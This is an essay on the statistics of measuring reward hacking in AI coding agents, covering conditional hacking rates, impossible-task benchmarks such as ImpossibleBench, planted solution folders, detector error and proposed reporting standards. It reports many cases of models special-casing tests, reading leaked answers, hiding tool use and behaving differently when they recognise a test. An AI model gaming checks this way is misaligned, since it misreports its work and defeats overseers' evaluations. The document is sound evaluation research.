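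### What makes a match valid

Some statisticians distrust principal stratification. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows which individuals belong to a stratum. Devan Mehrotra defended the method, which a landmark vaccine trial had used for its main analysis. Tchetgen Tchetgen considered the problem less serious when the control group has no access to the treatment. Runs with the exploit removed resemble that case. An evaluator can also repeat the same problem many times, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

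The comparison still needs assumptions, including that an available exploit never turns an honest pass into an honest failure. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* makes the equivalent assumption that telecare, the remote monitoring of patients at home, never shortens a patient's life. The hacking assumption could be false if a model runs out of time looking for an exploit it never finds. If that happened in 15 of the runs above, the evaluator would see 85 honest failures instead of 70 and estimate the conditional hacking rate at 15 percent instead of 30.

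Removing the exploit must also leave the honest task unchanged. The hardened environment in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* removed decoy files, which may have made honest work easier, but it also added stricter checks, which may have made it harder. These effects could cancel out in the average success rate. Cutting off the internet blocks documentation along with leaked answers, which makes honest work look harder than it was in the original runs.

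Telling a model not to cheat is weaker than removing the exploit, because some cheating may continue, as it did under the severe warning on Cybench. A stern warning may also make the model work harder.

Finally, the stratum of interest may be very small. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* warns that effects in a small or nonexistent stratum may not be clearly useful for decisions. If a model fails one routine task in a thousand, even a precise conditional hacking rate for those failures may matter little to a company that gives it only routine tasks. The rate would matter a lot if the company later gave the model harder work, but it might then be different.

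### When the evaluator finds no hacks

An evaluation with no hacks avoids the missing-result problem, since every run shows how honest work turned out. The remaining question is how high the hacking rate could be. If there are no hacks in n independent observations, the 95 percent upper bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3 divided by n. With no hacks in 500 runs, the bound is 0.6 percent per run. But if the model passed 475 of those runs honestly, only 25 show what it does when honest work fails, and the bound is 11 percent per failure. The same results are therefore compatible with a model that hacks about one time in nine when stuck.

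Even 11 percent is too low if the runs are not independent. Repeated attempts at one problem tend to have the same result, just as repeated tests of one person do. The next table compares the two extremes for 500 runs on 100 problems, with all 25 failures on the same five problems:

| | Runs fully independent | Runs on the same problem always agree |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound per run | 0.6% | 3.0% |
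| Upper bound per honest failure | 11% | 45% |

The truth is usually in between, but an evaluation with no observed hacks can't be used to estimate how strongly hacks cluster. The evaluator can use an estimate from a model that does hack, or take the more cautious approach of counting problems instead of runs.

For example, neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor Claude Opus 4.5 hacked on the standard variants of *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses a slightly stricter formula, which gives an upper bound of 1.3 percent on the hacking rate for both models. The sample seems to be 240 single steps and 35 chains per model. At the reported success rates, Sonnet failed about 38 of these and Opus about 32. Assuming that the failures were independent, the same formula gives an upper bound on the hacking rate per failure of about 9 percent for Sonnet and 11 percent for Opus.

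These bounds also cover only hacks that the benchmark's rules can detect. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs from across the benchmark found no missed hacks, but this is compatible with missed hacks in up to about 6 percent of unflagged runs. That is more than four times the 1.3 percent bound for the two Claude models. Checking more unflagged runs might therefore reduce the uncertainty more than running the models again.

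### Gaps that no correction can fill

If a model solves every problem, there are no honest failures to count, and its conditional hacking rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The rate is equally unknown at any difficulty level the benchmark leaves out. Re-weighting has no measured rate to use at that level, and a fitted curve's estimate there comes from the curve's assumed shape. A correction also can't show how a model would respond to a kind of exploit that none of the problems offered.

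In research on test scores, Šimkovic and Träuble similarly conclude that a good analysis can at best turn a biased result into an uncertain one, and that reducing the uncertainty requires changing the test itself. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, a simulation study of health questionnaires, finds that some Tobit models work under specific assumptions, but still states that "design trumps analysis in most scenarios". In a hacking evaluation, one attempt at each of 25 problems that the model cannot solve would provide as many honest failures as 500 runs on problems it solves 95 percent of the time.

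## Test designs that remove the honest route or plant a detectable shortcut

The quickest way to collect honest failures is to use problems that nobody can solve honestly. Evaluators can also plant a shortcut in solvable problems and record its use automatically, or give each model problems near the limit of its ability.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that no program could both follow the task description and pass. For example, one LiveCodeBench problem asks for a count of certain integers in a range. For one set of inputs the correct answer is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The paper calls this a one-off task. A conflicting task keeps the original test and adds another that requires a different result for the same input.

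The model can read and edit the tests, and it can submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests. Its instructions are to prioritize the description over the tests and not to change the tests, so any pass violates the instructions.

Removing the honest route sets the honest solve rate s to zero in the formula for the observed hacking rate, so the hacking rate over all runs equals the conditional hacking rate p. This rate counts only successful hacks, because a model that tries to cheat and fails gets the same score as one that never tried. The design can't estimate g, the rate of unnecessary hacking, because no run could have passed honestly.

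In a later experiment, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested Claude models on original and altered LiveCodeBench problems and showed how much an ordinary benchmark can hide. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29 of 30 original problems, so it had almost no reason to cheat. On the one-off versions of 90 problems, it cheated on 39 (43 percent), always by writing code that treated the altered test as a special case. On the original problems, a language-model judge found code tailored to a test in only 3 of 202 passing solutions by Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Haiku 5.5, all on one problem whose test contradicted its description.

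The design works only if the altered tasks are impossible. Zhong and colleagues ran each altered SWE-bench task with the known correct fix and again with no fix, both of which should fail. They removed the tasks where either run passed, which were 8.8 percent of the one-off tasks and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They could not check the 103 LiveCodeBench problems this way because those have no standard solutions. The SWE-bench check also missed some faults. Khursheed, Morris and Roger later dropped 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones as broken in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026).

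Khursheed and colleagues also provide some evidence that the rates change with a model's propensity to hack. After they trained GPT-OSS-20B in coding environments that rewarded hacking, its hacking rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3 to 38 percent. Its rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks rose only slightly, so a large change in propensity may show up on one set of impossible tasks and barely on another.

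### One model, many rates

Removing the ceiling did not produce one stable number for each model. These are Zhong and colleagues' results for GPT-5:

| Tasks | Conditions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| One-off SWE-bench | Strict prompt | 76% |
| Conflicting SWE-bench | Looser prompt | 66% |
| Conflicting SWE-bench | Strict prompt | 54% |
| Conflicting SWE-bench | Strict prompt, option to flag the task for a human | 9% |
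| Conflicting LiveCodeBench | Loose prompt | 92% |
| Conflicting LiveCodeBench | Strict prompt | 1% |
| One-off LiveCodeBench | Strict prompt | 2.9% |

The strict prompt tells the model to stop and explain if a test contradicts the description, and not to shape its code around the tests. The loosest prompt tells it to follow the description and pass all the tests, which is impossible when the two conflict. A model that adds a special case under the loosest prompt has arguably just followed one of two conflicting instructions. The 92 percent is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty than the 76 percent, which GPT-5 reached despite clear instructions to stop.

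Letting the model flag a task, which ends the run immediately, cut o3's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 49 to 12 percent but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Some of the cheating by OpenAI's models may therefore have occurred because the default setup kept returning failed tests and gave them no accepted way to give up.

Prompts can also change the gap between models. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives hacking rates on Anthropic's own impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview hacked in 37.5 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 45.0 percent. With a prompt against hacking, the rates fell to 20.0 and 37.5 percent, so the gap grew from 7.5 to 17.5 percentage points.

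Results for 2026 models vary even more. In Ghosh's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on 2.8 percent of impossible LiveCodeBench tasks and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 percent. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 percent overall, with a rate of 43 percent on one-off tasks and zero on conflicting ones. The zero may partly reflect that cheating is harder on conflicting tasks, because a single special case can't satisfy two contradictory tests. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four other recent models on ImpossibleBench and found hacking on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. Rates that high create a ceiling effect in the hacking rate itself, which makes it hard to tell the models apart.

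In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash seven conflicting SWE-bench tasks and listed escalation to a human among their options. The results were at the other extreme, with no edits to the protected tests in 46 runs where the prompt contained only the contradiction. But Zhang counted only edits to the tests, whereas ImpossibleBench counts every pass, including those earned by special-casing the tests.

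### What difficulty does when honest success is impossible

On impossible SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating when the original task was easy. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because the honest solve rate is zero at every difficulty level. More likely, a model has to understand the code before it can make a contradictory test pass, and this takes longer in a complicated project. Only successful hacks count and each run is limited to 50 turns, so models may have tried to cheat just as often on the harder tasks.

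Models may also arrive at the hack differently than they would on a hard problem. Ghosh found that the median case of cheating by the three Claude models came at the fourth turn. In 16 of 55 cases, the model wrote the special case before running any tests. The number of consecutive test failures beforehand predicted cheating no better than chance. These models could read the test file, notice the contradiction and write code to fit it without many failed attempts first. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues saw a slower build-up to cheating in Qwen3.6-27B on similar tasks, so models probably differ. The p measured on impossible tasks partly reflects a model's response to a visible contradiction, and it may not match the p for a problem that is merely too hard.

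Some designs remove the honest way to pass but leave the tests unchanged. *Under Pressure* (2026) uses four coding tasks whose stated requirements are impossible, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed amount of time. The honest response is to admit that the task can't be done, and the shortcut is to hardcode the visible test cases. Anthropic has added a security puzzle with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, after those tests failed to reveal serious misbehavior in advance.

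### Planted shortcuts

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method of the earlier Wordle and Tower of Hanoi experiments to 89 practical tasks from Terminal Bench. Roth and colleagues added a folder to the agent's workspace with the reference solution and the grading tests, as though someone had left them there by accident. A monitoring program records each time the agent reads or writes one of these files.

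Such a record proves that the agent accessed a file, but not that it used the contents. It also doesn't always prove that the agent broke a rule. The researchers describe the folder's readme file as a sign that agents should stay out, but it only explains what the files are for. In one run with no instruction about hacking, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

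Roth and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the monitor misses any exploit they did not plant. The rates are lower bounds if every access to the leaked files counts as a hack, but counting only solutions that relied on those files could give a lower rate.

They ran five models on every task under several instructions. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files:

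| Model | No instruction | Asked to avoid hacks in general | Told not to access solution or test files | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The researchers consider the general request the most realistic condition, since a developer can ask an agent not to hack but can't list exploits that nobody has discovered yet. The request roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, though chance could explain the increase. In one run, Gemini reasoned that applying the leaked solution was "valid problem-solving".

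With the general request in place, agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, the opposite of the ImpossibleBench result. The two findings are compatible because a harder task makes it harder to satisfy a contradictory test but no harder to read a leaked file. However, the researchers measured difficulty by how long models took to solve a task, and a longer run also gives an agent more chances to come across the folder.

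Planting a shortcut does not remove the ceiling, because an agent may have little use for the leak on tasks it can solve quickly. For 40 of the 89 tasks, models' average solve time was five minutes or less. The design measures the overall rate, (1 − s)p + sg, for one kind of exploit. It reduces the floor effect by making the exploit easy to reach, and it makes detection reliable. An evaluator would also need runs without the leak to separate p from g.

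How often a model uses one planted exploit may be a poor guide to how often it uses others. Among the four models that Roth and colleagues also ran on ImpossibleBench, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, the same four models hacked in at most 2 percent of runs.

### Problems matched to each model

Adaptive difficulty means choosing problems near each model's limit. Computerized exams do this by picking each question based on the candidate's earlier answers. Hacking evaluations seem to have rarely used it, so the numbers below are invented.

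Suppose a weak model solves 50 percent of a benchmark and a strong one solves 95 percent. In 1,000 runs each, the weak model has 500 honest failures and the strong one has 50. If each model instead gets problems that it solves about 20 percent of the time, 200 runs produce about 160 honest failures per model. Each of these runs gives about 19 times as much information about a model's propensity to hack, p, as a run at a solve rate of 95 percent, assuming p is 0.2.

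To find problems that a model can't solve honestly, the evaluator has to test it with the exploit closed. Suppose a model can honestly solve 60 of 100 problems and always hacks 20 of the others. With the exploit open, it passes 80. An evaluator who keeps only the 20 problems the model fails will discard every problem it hacks and conclude that it never hacks. The evaluator also needs to count hacks in new runs, because a model that failed a problem once or twice may not usually fail it.

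The drawback is that the models no longer take the same test. The strong model's problems might be day-long changes to a large codebase, while the weak model's might be short puzzles. If the strong model hacks in 30 percent of its failures and the weak one in 10 percent, the strong model may be more prone to hacking, or the longer tasks may offer more time and more places to find an exploit. Item response theory solves this problem for ability by estimating each question's difficulty, but comparing how prone models are to hacking would also require estimating how tempting each problem is to hack.

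Adaptive selection therefore estimates p at a chosen solve rate, but it can't show which model would hack more on a given task. Adding some problems that every model attempts would help. The simpler alternative is to give every model the same hard set. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding ability, selects difficult tasks written by engineers and evaluates them under a fixed protocol. This keeps the comparison fair, but the ceiling effect returns as models improve.

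### Whether impossible tasks are too artificial

Shetty and Jain object that synthetic tasks such as those in ImpossibleBench test whether models can exploit a bad specification, not whether they exploit real engineering problems. They also argue that impossible tasks are unnecessary, since models hacked often enough on GSO's difficult but solvable ones. Jain later found more support for this, reporting in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63 percent of the successful fixes by one configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro came from retrieving the published fix.

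*Reward Hacking Benchmark* describes ImpossibleBench as a measure of a model's capability to fabricate a solution, and its own solvable tasks as a measure of propensity. The description of ImpossibleBench seems wrong. A change of prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 percent without changing what the model could do, so the rate must depend heavily on propensity.

The main argument for impossible tasks is that their labels are nearly certain. On realistic tasks, someone has to decide whether each suspicious run was a hack, which can be very difficult. *ProgramBench* (2026) had models rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the models had internet access, the nine judges flagged cheating on 20 to 36 percent of tasks for the three stronger models, but they disagreed with each other on 40 to 57 percent of the tasks. With that much disagreement, a difference of a few points between models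 means little.

Evaluators can also use known labels to test the judges themselves. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to detect cheating in transcripts where it had succeeded. The models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks. An evaluator who relied on similar judges for realistic repair work could miss about half of the hacks without knowing it.

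Bad specifications are also common in practice. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports repairing or removing 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks after audits that included comparing the instructions with the tests. Answers like the planted ones also appear in real benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman report that agents found the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file, where it had been left by mistake.

A model's hacking rate on impossible tasks doesn't predict how often it will hack in ordinary use, because that also depends on how often it gets stuck, and on impossible tasks it always does. On realistic tasks, a rate like GSO's mixes the model's propensity to hack with the difficulty of the tasks. Evaluators therefore need the control that impossible tasks provide to compare propensities, and realistic tasks to forecast behavior in a particular job.

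### Whether models recognize the test

A model might recognize a contradictory test or a folder of answers as a trap and behave better, which would make the measured cheating rate too low. This is plausible because Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less in one environment when peralice told it that it was in a benchmark.

Models rarely say that they have recognized an impossible task. In Ghosh's experiment, only 1 of 570 transcripts without a monitoring notice contained a remark that the task looked like a test. But the models' reasoning was hidden, and Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly wrote no visible text. Even visible reasoning might not show whether a model had recognized the task as impossible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains.

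Some of the planted leaks seem to have fooled the models. When Kimi K3 found the folder of solutions, it wrote "JACKPOT!" in its reasoning and planned how to use the files. In Zhang's experiment, however, Gemini often treated a report that another agent had edited the tests as a trap or an attempt to manipulate it.

Even on tasks drawn from real software, models can show signs of knowing they are in a benchmark. Snorkel (2026) found such signs in 49 percent of Claude Fable 5's runs, 16.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's and 2 percent of GPT-5.5's. The signs tended to appear alongside searches for a leaked solution, so a model that recognizes a benchmark may hack more, perhaps because it infers that an answer exists somewhere.

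Recognizing a test may also have little effect on a model's behavior. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but this awareness has so far changed its behavior only modestly. Telling a model that it is being watched can have a large effect, but so can a plain rule. Ghosh found that Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 one-off tasks with no notice, 8 when told that an AI reviewer would check for cheating, and 1 when told not to special-case tests. Because the plain rule reduced cheating even further, the drop from 22 to 8 doesn't show that the model behaved well only because it expected to be caught.

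A better check would compare altered tests with accidentally faulty ones, using the same prompt and tools for both. If models recognize altered tests and hack less because of it, they should hack more on the accidentally faulty ones. Existing results fit this pattern but don't establish it. GPT-5 hardcoded answers on 4 of EvilGenie's 9 accidentally faulty problems, but cheated on only 2.9 percent of ImpossibleBench's altered "one-off" LiveCodeBench tasks. However, the ImpossibleBench prompt told GPT-5 to stop if a test was wrong, and prompt wording alone can produce a larger difference than this one.

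## What a reported hacking rate needs to state

Changing the prompt, exploit or difficulty can shift a model's hacking rate by more than the usual gap between two models, so a published rate is hard to interpret without some details of the test. The seven requirements below are a proposal, not an established standard.

1. The honest solve rate, measured with the exploits removed. Without it, readers can't tell how often the model had a reason to hack. To check it, the evaluator runs the same problems again with the exploits closed and everything else unchanged.
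2. The hacking rate by difficulty band, with the bands set separately for each model. An overall average hides what happens on the few problems where the model struggles. The bands could be problems that the model solves more than 90 percent of the time with the exploits closed, 50 to 90 percent, 10 to 50 percent, and less than 10 percent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* separates standard from hard variants, but the variants are the same for every model, and a strong model may find both easy. Readers can check that the bands add up to the overall rate.
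3. The number of honest failures, with a confidence interval based on it. Ten thousand runs are weak evidence about hacking under failure if honest work would have failed in only 20 of them. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) gives 95 percent intervals for seven models' average rates of specification gaming, which is good practice, but an interval around an overall rate doesn't show the uncertainty per failure. Readers can recompute the interval if the evaluator publishes the counts.
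4. Results for recency-held-out problems, meaning those first published after the model's training cutoff. A model gets stuck less often on problems it has memorized. The check is to list each problem's publication date beside the cutoff and compare conditional hacking rates on the two sides.
5. Evidence that an exploit was available and within the model's reach. Otherwise, a low rate may be a floor effect. The evaluator can check by asking the model, in separate runs, to find and use the exploit.
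6. The detector's error rates, with attempted and successful hacks counted separately. At low rates, a detector's mistakes can outnumber the hacks. People can check a sample of flagged and unflagged runs by hand.
7. The mix of difficulties to which the rate is meant to apply. The same model can have a rate of 1 percent on one mix and 10 percent on another. Readers can check the rate by re-weighting the difficulty bands to the stated mix.

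### Solve rates and reach

An ordinary pass rate is a poor substitute for the honest solve rate because it includes cheated passes. Warning the model not to cheat is also a poor substitute for closing the exploit. Kouremetis and colleagues report that four of the 22 models cheated more on Cybench when prompted not to cheat.

An experiment in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows why a model's ability to find exploits needs to be tested separately from its propensity to use them. After training on examples of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of the exploits in a set of 13 new types when the prompt asked them to look. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, but Qwen did so in under 5 percent. Qwen's low rate alone could have meant that it couldn't find the exploits, but it found about as many as GPT-OSS when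 asked, so the two models differ mostly in propensity. The exploits that neither model found when asked provide no evidence of restraint.

An evaluator who plants the exploit, as Roth and colleagues did in their terminal tasks, still has to show that the model can find and use it.

### How many runs to plan for

If a model hacks in a share p of its honest failures, the chance of seeing at least one hack in n independent failures is

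1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95 percent chance when p is 0.05, n has to be 59. The number of runs needed to collect that many failures depends on the honest solve rate:

| Conditional hacking rate | Honest failures needed | Runs at a 95% solve rate | Runs at a 50% solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 280 | 28 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 118 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 | 598 |

The run counts are averages, and they assume that the detector catches every hack and that the model never hacks unnecessarily.

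Seeing one hack only shows that the rate is above zero. To estimate a conditional rate of 5 percent to within 2.5 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 290 honest failures, or 5,800 runs at a 95 percent solve rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between two models with conditional rates of 5 and 10 percent, the evaluator needs about 430 honest failures from each, which means 8,600 runs per model at a 95 percent solve rate and 860 at 50 percent.

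Repeated attempts at one problem count for less than attempts at different problems. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between attempts at the same problem, then m attempts are worth

m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five attempts are worth 1.67, so the 59 independent failures become 177 actual ones. Adding attempts soon stops helping. However often the evaluator repeats a problem, it is never worth more than 1/ρ independent attempts, or two in this example. A set of 25 problems could therefore never supply the equivalent of 59 independent failures at that correlation. The evaluator would have to find more problems.

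Runs must also be isolated from each other, because agents copy hacks they see. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. An evaluator who let agents share a workspace might count the same hack dozens of times.

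Memory carried from one task to the next has a similar effect. Vaid gave agents a new problem with no record of teammates' work. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on it, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) start every run of their machine-learning benchmark in a fresh workspace, which prevents hacks from spreading through leftover files.

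### When false alarms outnumber hacks

Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of hacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs. This would be quite a good detector, but it could not measure a hacking rate below 1 percent without further checks. The table shows what it would report in 10,000 runs:

| True hacking rate | Hacks flagged | Honest runs flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 1.0% |
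| 0.2% | 18 | 100 | 1.2% |
| 0.8% | 72 | 99 | 1.7% |
| 8.0% | 720 | 92 | 8.1% |

A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would report a 1 percent hacking rate for a model that never hacks. If two models hack rarely, one might hack four times as often as the other but have a reported rate less than one and a half times as high. The same detector is accurate enough for most purposes when the true rate is 8 percent.

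If the evaluator knows how often the detector makes each kind of error, the true rate is

(reported rate − false-alarm rate)/(share of hacks caught − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is difficult to measure precisely enough. If the detector flags none of 300 honest runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1 percent. Showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 honest runs without a false alarm.

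Reviewing every flag by hand usually takes less work. With a true rate of 0.8 percent, that means reading 171 transcripts instead of thousands. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the missed hacks. To check for missed hacks, AISI tested its automated monitor on examples of cheating that people had identified, and it describes its published cheating rates as lower-bound estimates. Such a test may overstate how many hacks a monitor catches, because the hacks that people find are probably easier to spot. Gabor and colleagues found their language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases, but that result doesn't show how well such judges do in ambiguous ones.

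To separate attempts from successes, an evaluator needs a record of what the agent did as well as its final score. Atinafu and Cohen track changes to the code and log which files the agent opens. An evaluator can then count tampering with the grader even when the agent gains nothing by it.

A detector's error rate also depends on the definition of a hack. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra play chess under a prompt that described the game as a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of ability that required the model to rely on its own reasoning, and Astra did not use the engine in any of five games.

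Hoang argues that the original prompt left room for a model to count its tools as part of its ability. The model's failure to disclose the engine makes that reading harder to accept, but it is still possible. Whether a detector that flags all 20 games is entirely right or entirely wrong depends on how hacking is defined. Five games under the clearer prompt are too few to give a precise rate, and the true rate could still be as high as 45 percent, but chance can't explain the drop from 20 out of 20.

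### Gray Swan's tracker

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that average cheating rates across Gray Swan's 25 scenarios in December 2026 ranged from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 percent. Cheating here includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using.

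Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. If each of the 25 scenarios had one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and Astra's 0.8 percent would be a single run. But GPT-6.2 Sol's rate is 1.1 percent, which isn't a multiple of 0.8 percent. Some scenarios probably have several variants, so 125 is only a working figure.

One hack in 125 independent runs gives a 95 percent interval of about 0.1 to 4.4 percent for the hacking rate. If repeats of a scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 125 runs are equivalent to about 42 independent ones, and the upper end rises to about 10 percent. If the published interval for Opus 5.5, from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, is a 95 percent interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce, so the working figure of 125 runs is at least plausible.

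These numbers do not firmly establish Astra's lead over Opus 5.5. If the two models had the same true rate, a gap as large as one hack versus five would still arise by chance about 20% of the time.

Gemini 3.8 Flash very probably has a greater propensity to cheat than Astra, at least with these exploits. Chance can't explain the gap in their hacking rates, and task difficulty probably can't either. If both models hacked only when honest work failed, and were equally likely to hack when it did, Gemini would have to fail in at least 62.8 percent of its runs and Astra in no more than about 1.3 percent. Such a wide gap in ability seems unlikely on tasks that Gray Swan calls ordinary.

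The next table compares the tracker's headline results with the seven requirements. Gray Swan also publishes a methodology and fuller data for each model and environment, so "not stated" refers only to the headline results, which are what most readers compare.

| Requirement | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solve rate | Not stated | |
| Difficulty bands for each model | Not stated | Results by environment are not a substitute, since one environment may contain easy and hard tasks |
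| Honest failures, with an interval | Partly met | The intervals are for the rate over all runs |
| Recency-held-out problems | Mostly met | Gray Swan writes the scenarios and keeps them private, though models may know similar tasks |
| Exploit available and within reach | Partly met | Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to average 62.8 percent |
| Detector errors, attempts and successes | Not stated | |
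| Intended mix of difficulties | Partly met | The tasks are "ordinary" and each scenario has equal weight, but no workload is specified |

The detector's error rates are the most important missing information for models with hacking rates near zero. If Astra's rate comes from one flagged run, one false alarm would account for all of it, and one missed hack would mean the true rate is twice as high. A few such errors would barely change a rate of 50 or 60 percent.

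### A system card with the opposite strengths

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview measures hacking rates on impossible coding problems, so the honest solve rate is known to be zero and memorization can't raise it. The many successful hacks also show that exploits were achievable. The tracker's headline results are weakest on these points.

However, the impossible problems form a single band of difficulty, and the rates on them don't carry over to a realistic mix of tasks.

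The number of runs also matters. The card's rates were 37.5 percent for Mythos Preview and 45.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and 40 is the smallest number of runs that could produce both exactly. With 40 runs per model, the 95 percent intervals would be about 24 to 53 percent for Mythos Preview and 31 to 60 percent for Opus 4.6, and the difference between the models could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs per model, each interval would be about 10 points wide, and the difference would be more convincing.

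### Cost and private problems

Meeting all seven requirements takes more work than publishing one percentage. Some need no new runs, because the evaluator can use existing logs to count failures, sort results by date and separate attempts from successes. Measuring the honest solve rate roughly doubles the number of runs, but choosing harder problems reduces it by more. At a 50 percent solve rate, 118 runs with the exploit open and another 118 with it closed total a fifth of the 1,180 needed at 95 percent. Writing new problems and reading transcripts probably take more work than the runs.

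An evaluator with a small budget could start by counting the honest failures. If there are only five, no further analysis will support a claim that the model is honest when it fails, and the money is better spent on harder problems.

Evaluators also have good reason to keep problems private, since a developer could train on published ones. They can still meet the requirements by publishing the number of problems, runs, honest failures and hacks in each band, which reveals very little about the problems, and keeping the text secret. Details of the exploits are more sensitive, because a developer could train a model to avoid those particular exploits without making it more honest elsewhere. An outside auditor could inspect these details in confidence, and the evaluator could publish a few retired problems as examples.

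### When a raw rate is the right quantity

A company that wants to know how many hacks to expect each month has little use for a hacking rate conditional on failure. Of the two invented models compared earlier, Model B hacked in 30 percent of its failures and Model A in 5 percent, but B failed so rarely that its rate over all runs was lower (1.5 percent against 2.0). B is the better choice for this company by that measure, and correcting for difficulty would remove the advantage B gets from failing less often.

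The raw rate is the right number to report when the question is how often hacks will occur in real work, the test tasks are a fair sample of that work, and the model runs with the same tools and instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this kind, which forecasts misaligned behavior by simulating the company's internal coding traffic, so the tasks have the same mix of difficulties as that traffic. The simulation has more than 54,000 tasks, so sampling error is small and detector error becomes the main concern. A false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 540 false flags.

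However, companies tend to give harder work to better models. If the company moves on to tasks that B solves only 70 percent of the time, B's raw rate rises from 1.5 to 9 percent with no change in its propensity to hack. If A solves 30 percent of the new tasks, its rate rises only from 2 to 3.5 percent, and the company's earlier choice looks like a mistake. The company could have predicted this from the conditional rate, provided that it stayed about the same on harder tasks. The GPT-6 Astra card also includes a more relevant test, which checks whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot (a planted temptation) during difficult cybersecurity problems.

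A raw rate also counts every hack equally. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) suggests that models may cheat more severely when they are stuck or blocked from easier paths. If so, two models with the same raw rate could do very different amounts of damage, so a company would want to know how severe the hacks were as well as how many there were.

User reports can't give a raw hacking rate, because nobody knows how many runs they come from. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and an automated classifier labeled 217 of them (6 percent of the reports, not of the runs) as reward hacking. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than about a hardcoded test, and they can't report a hack they never noticed. A company that logs its own agents' runs and checks a random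 sample knows how many runs there were and doesn't depend on what users notice or choose to post.
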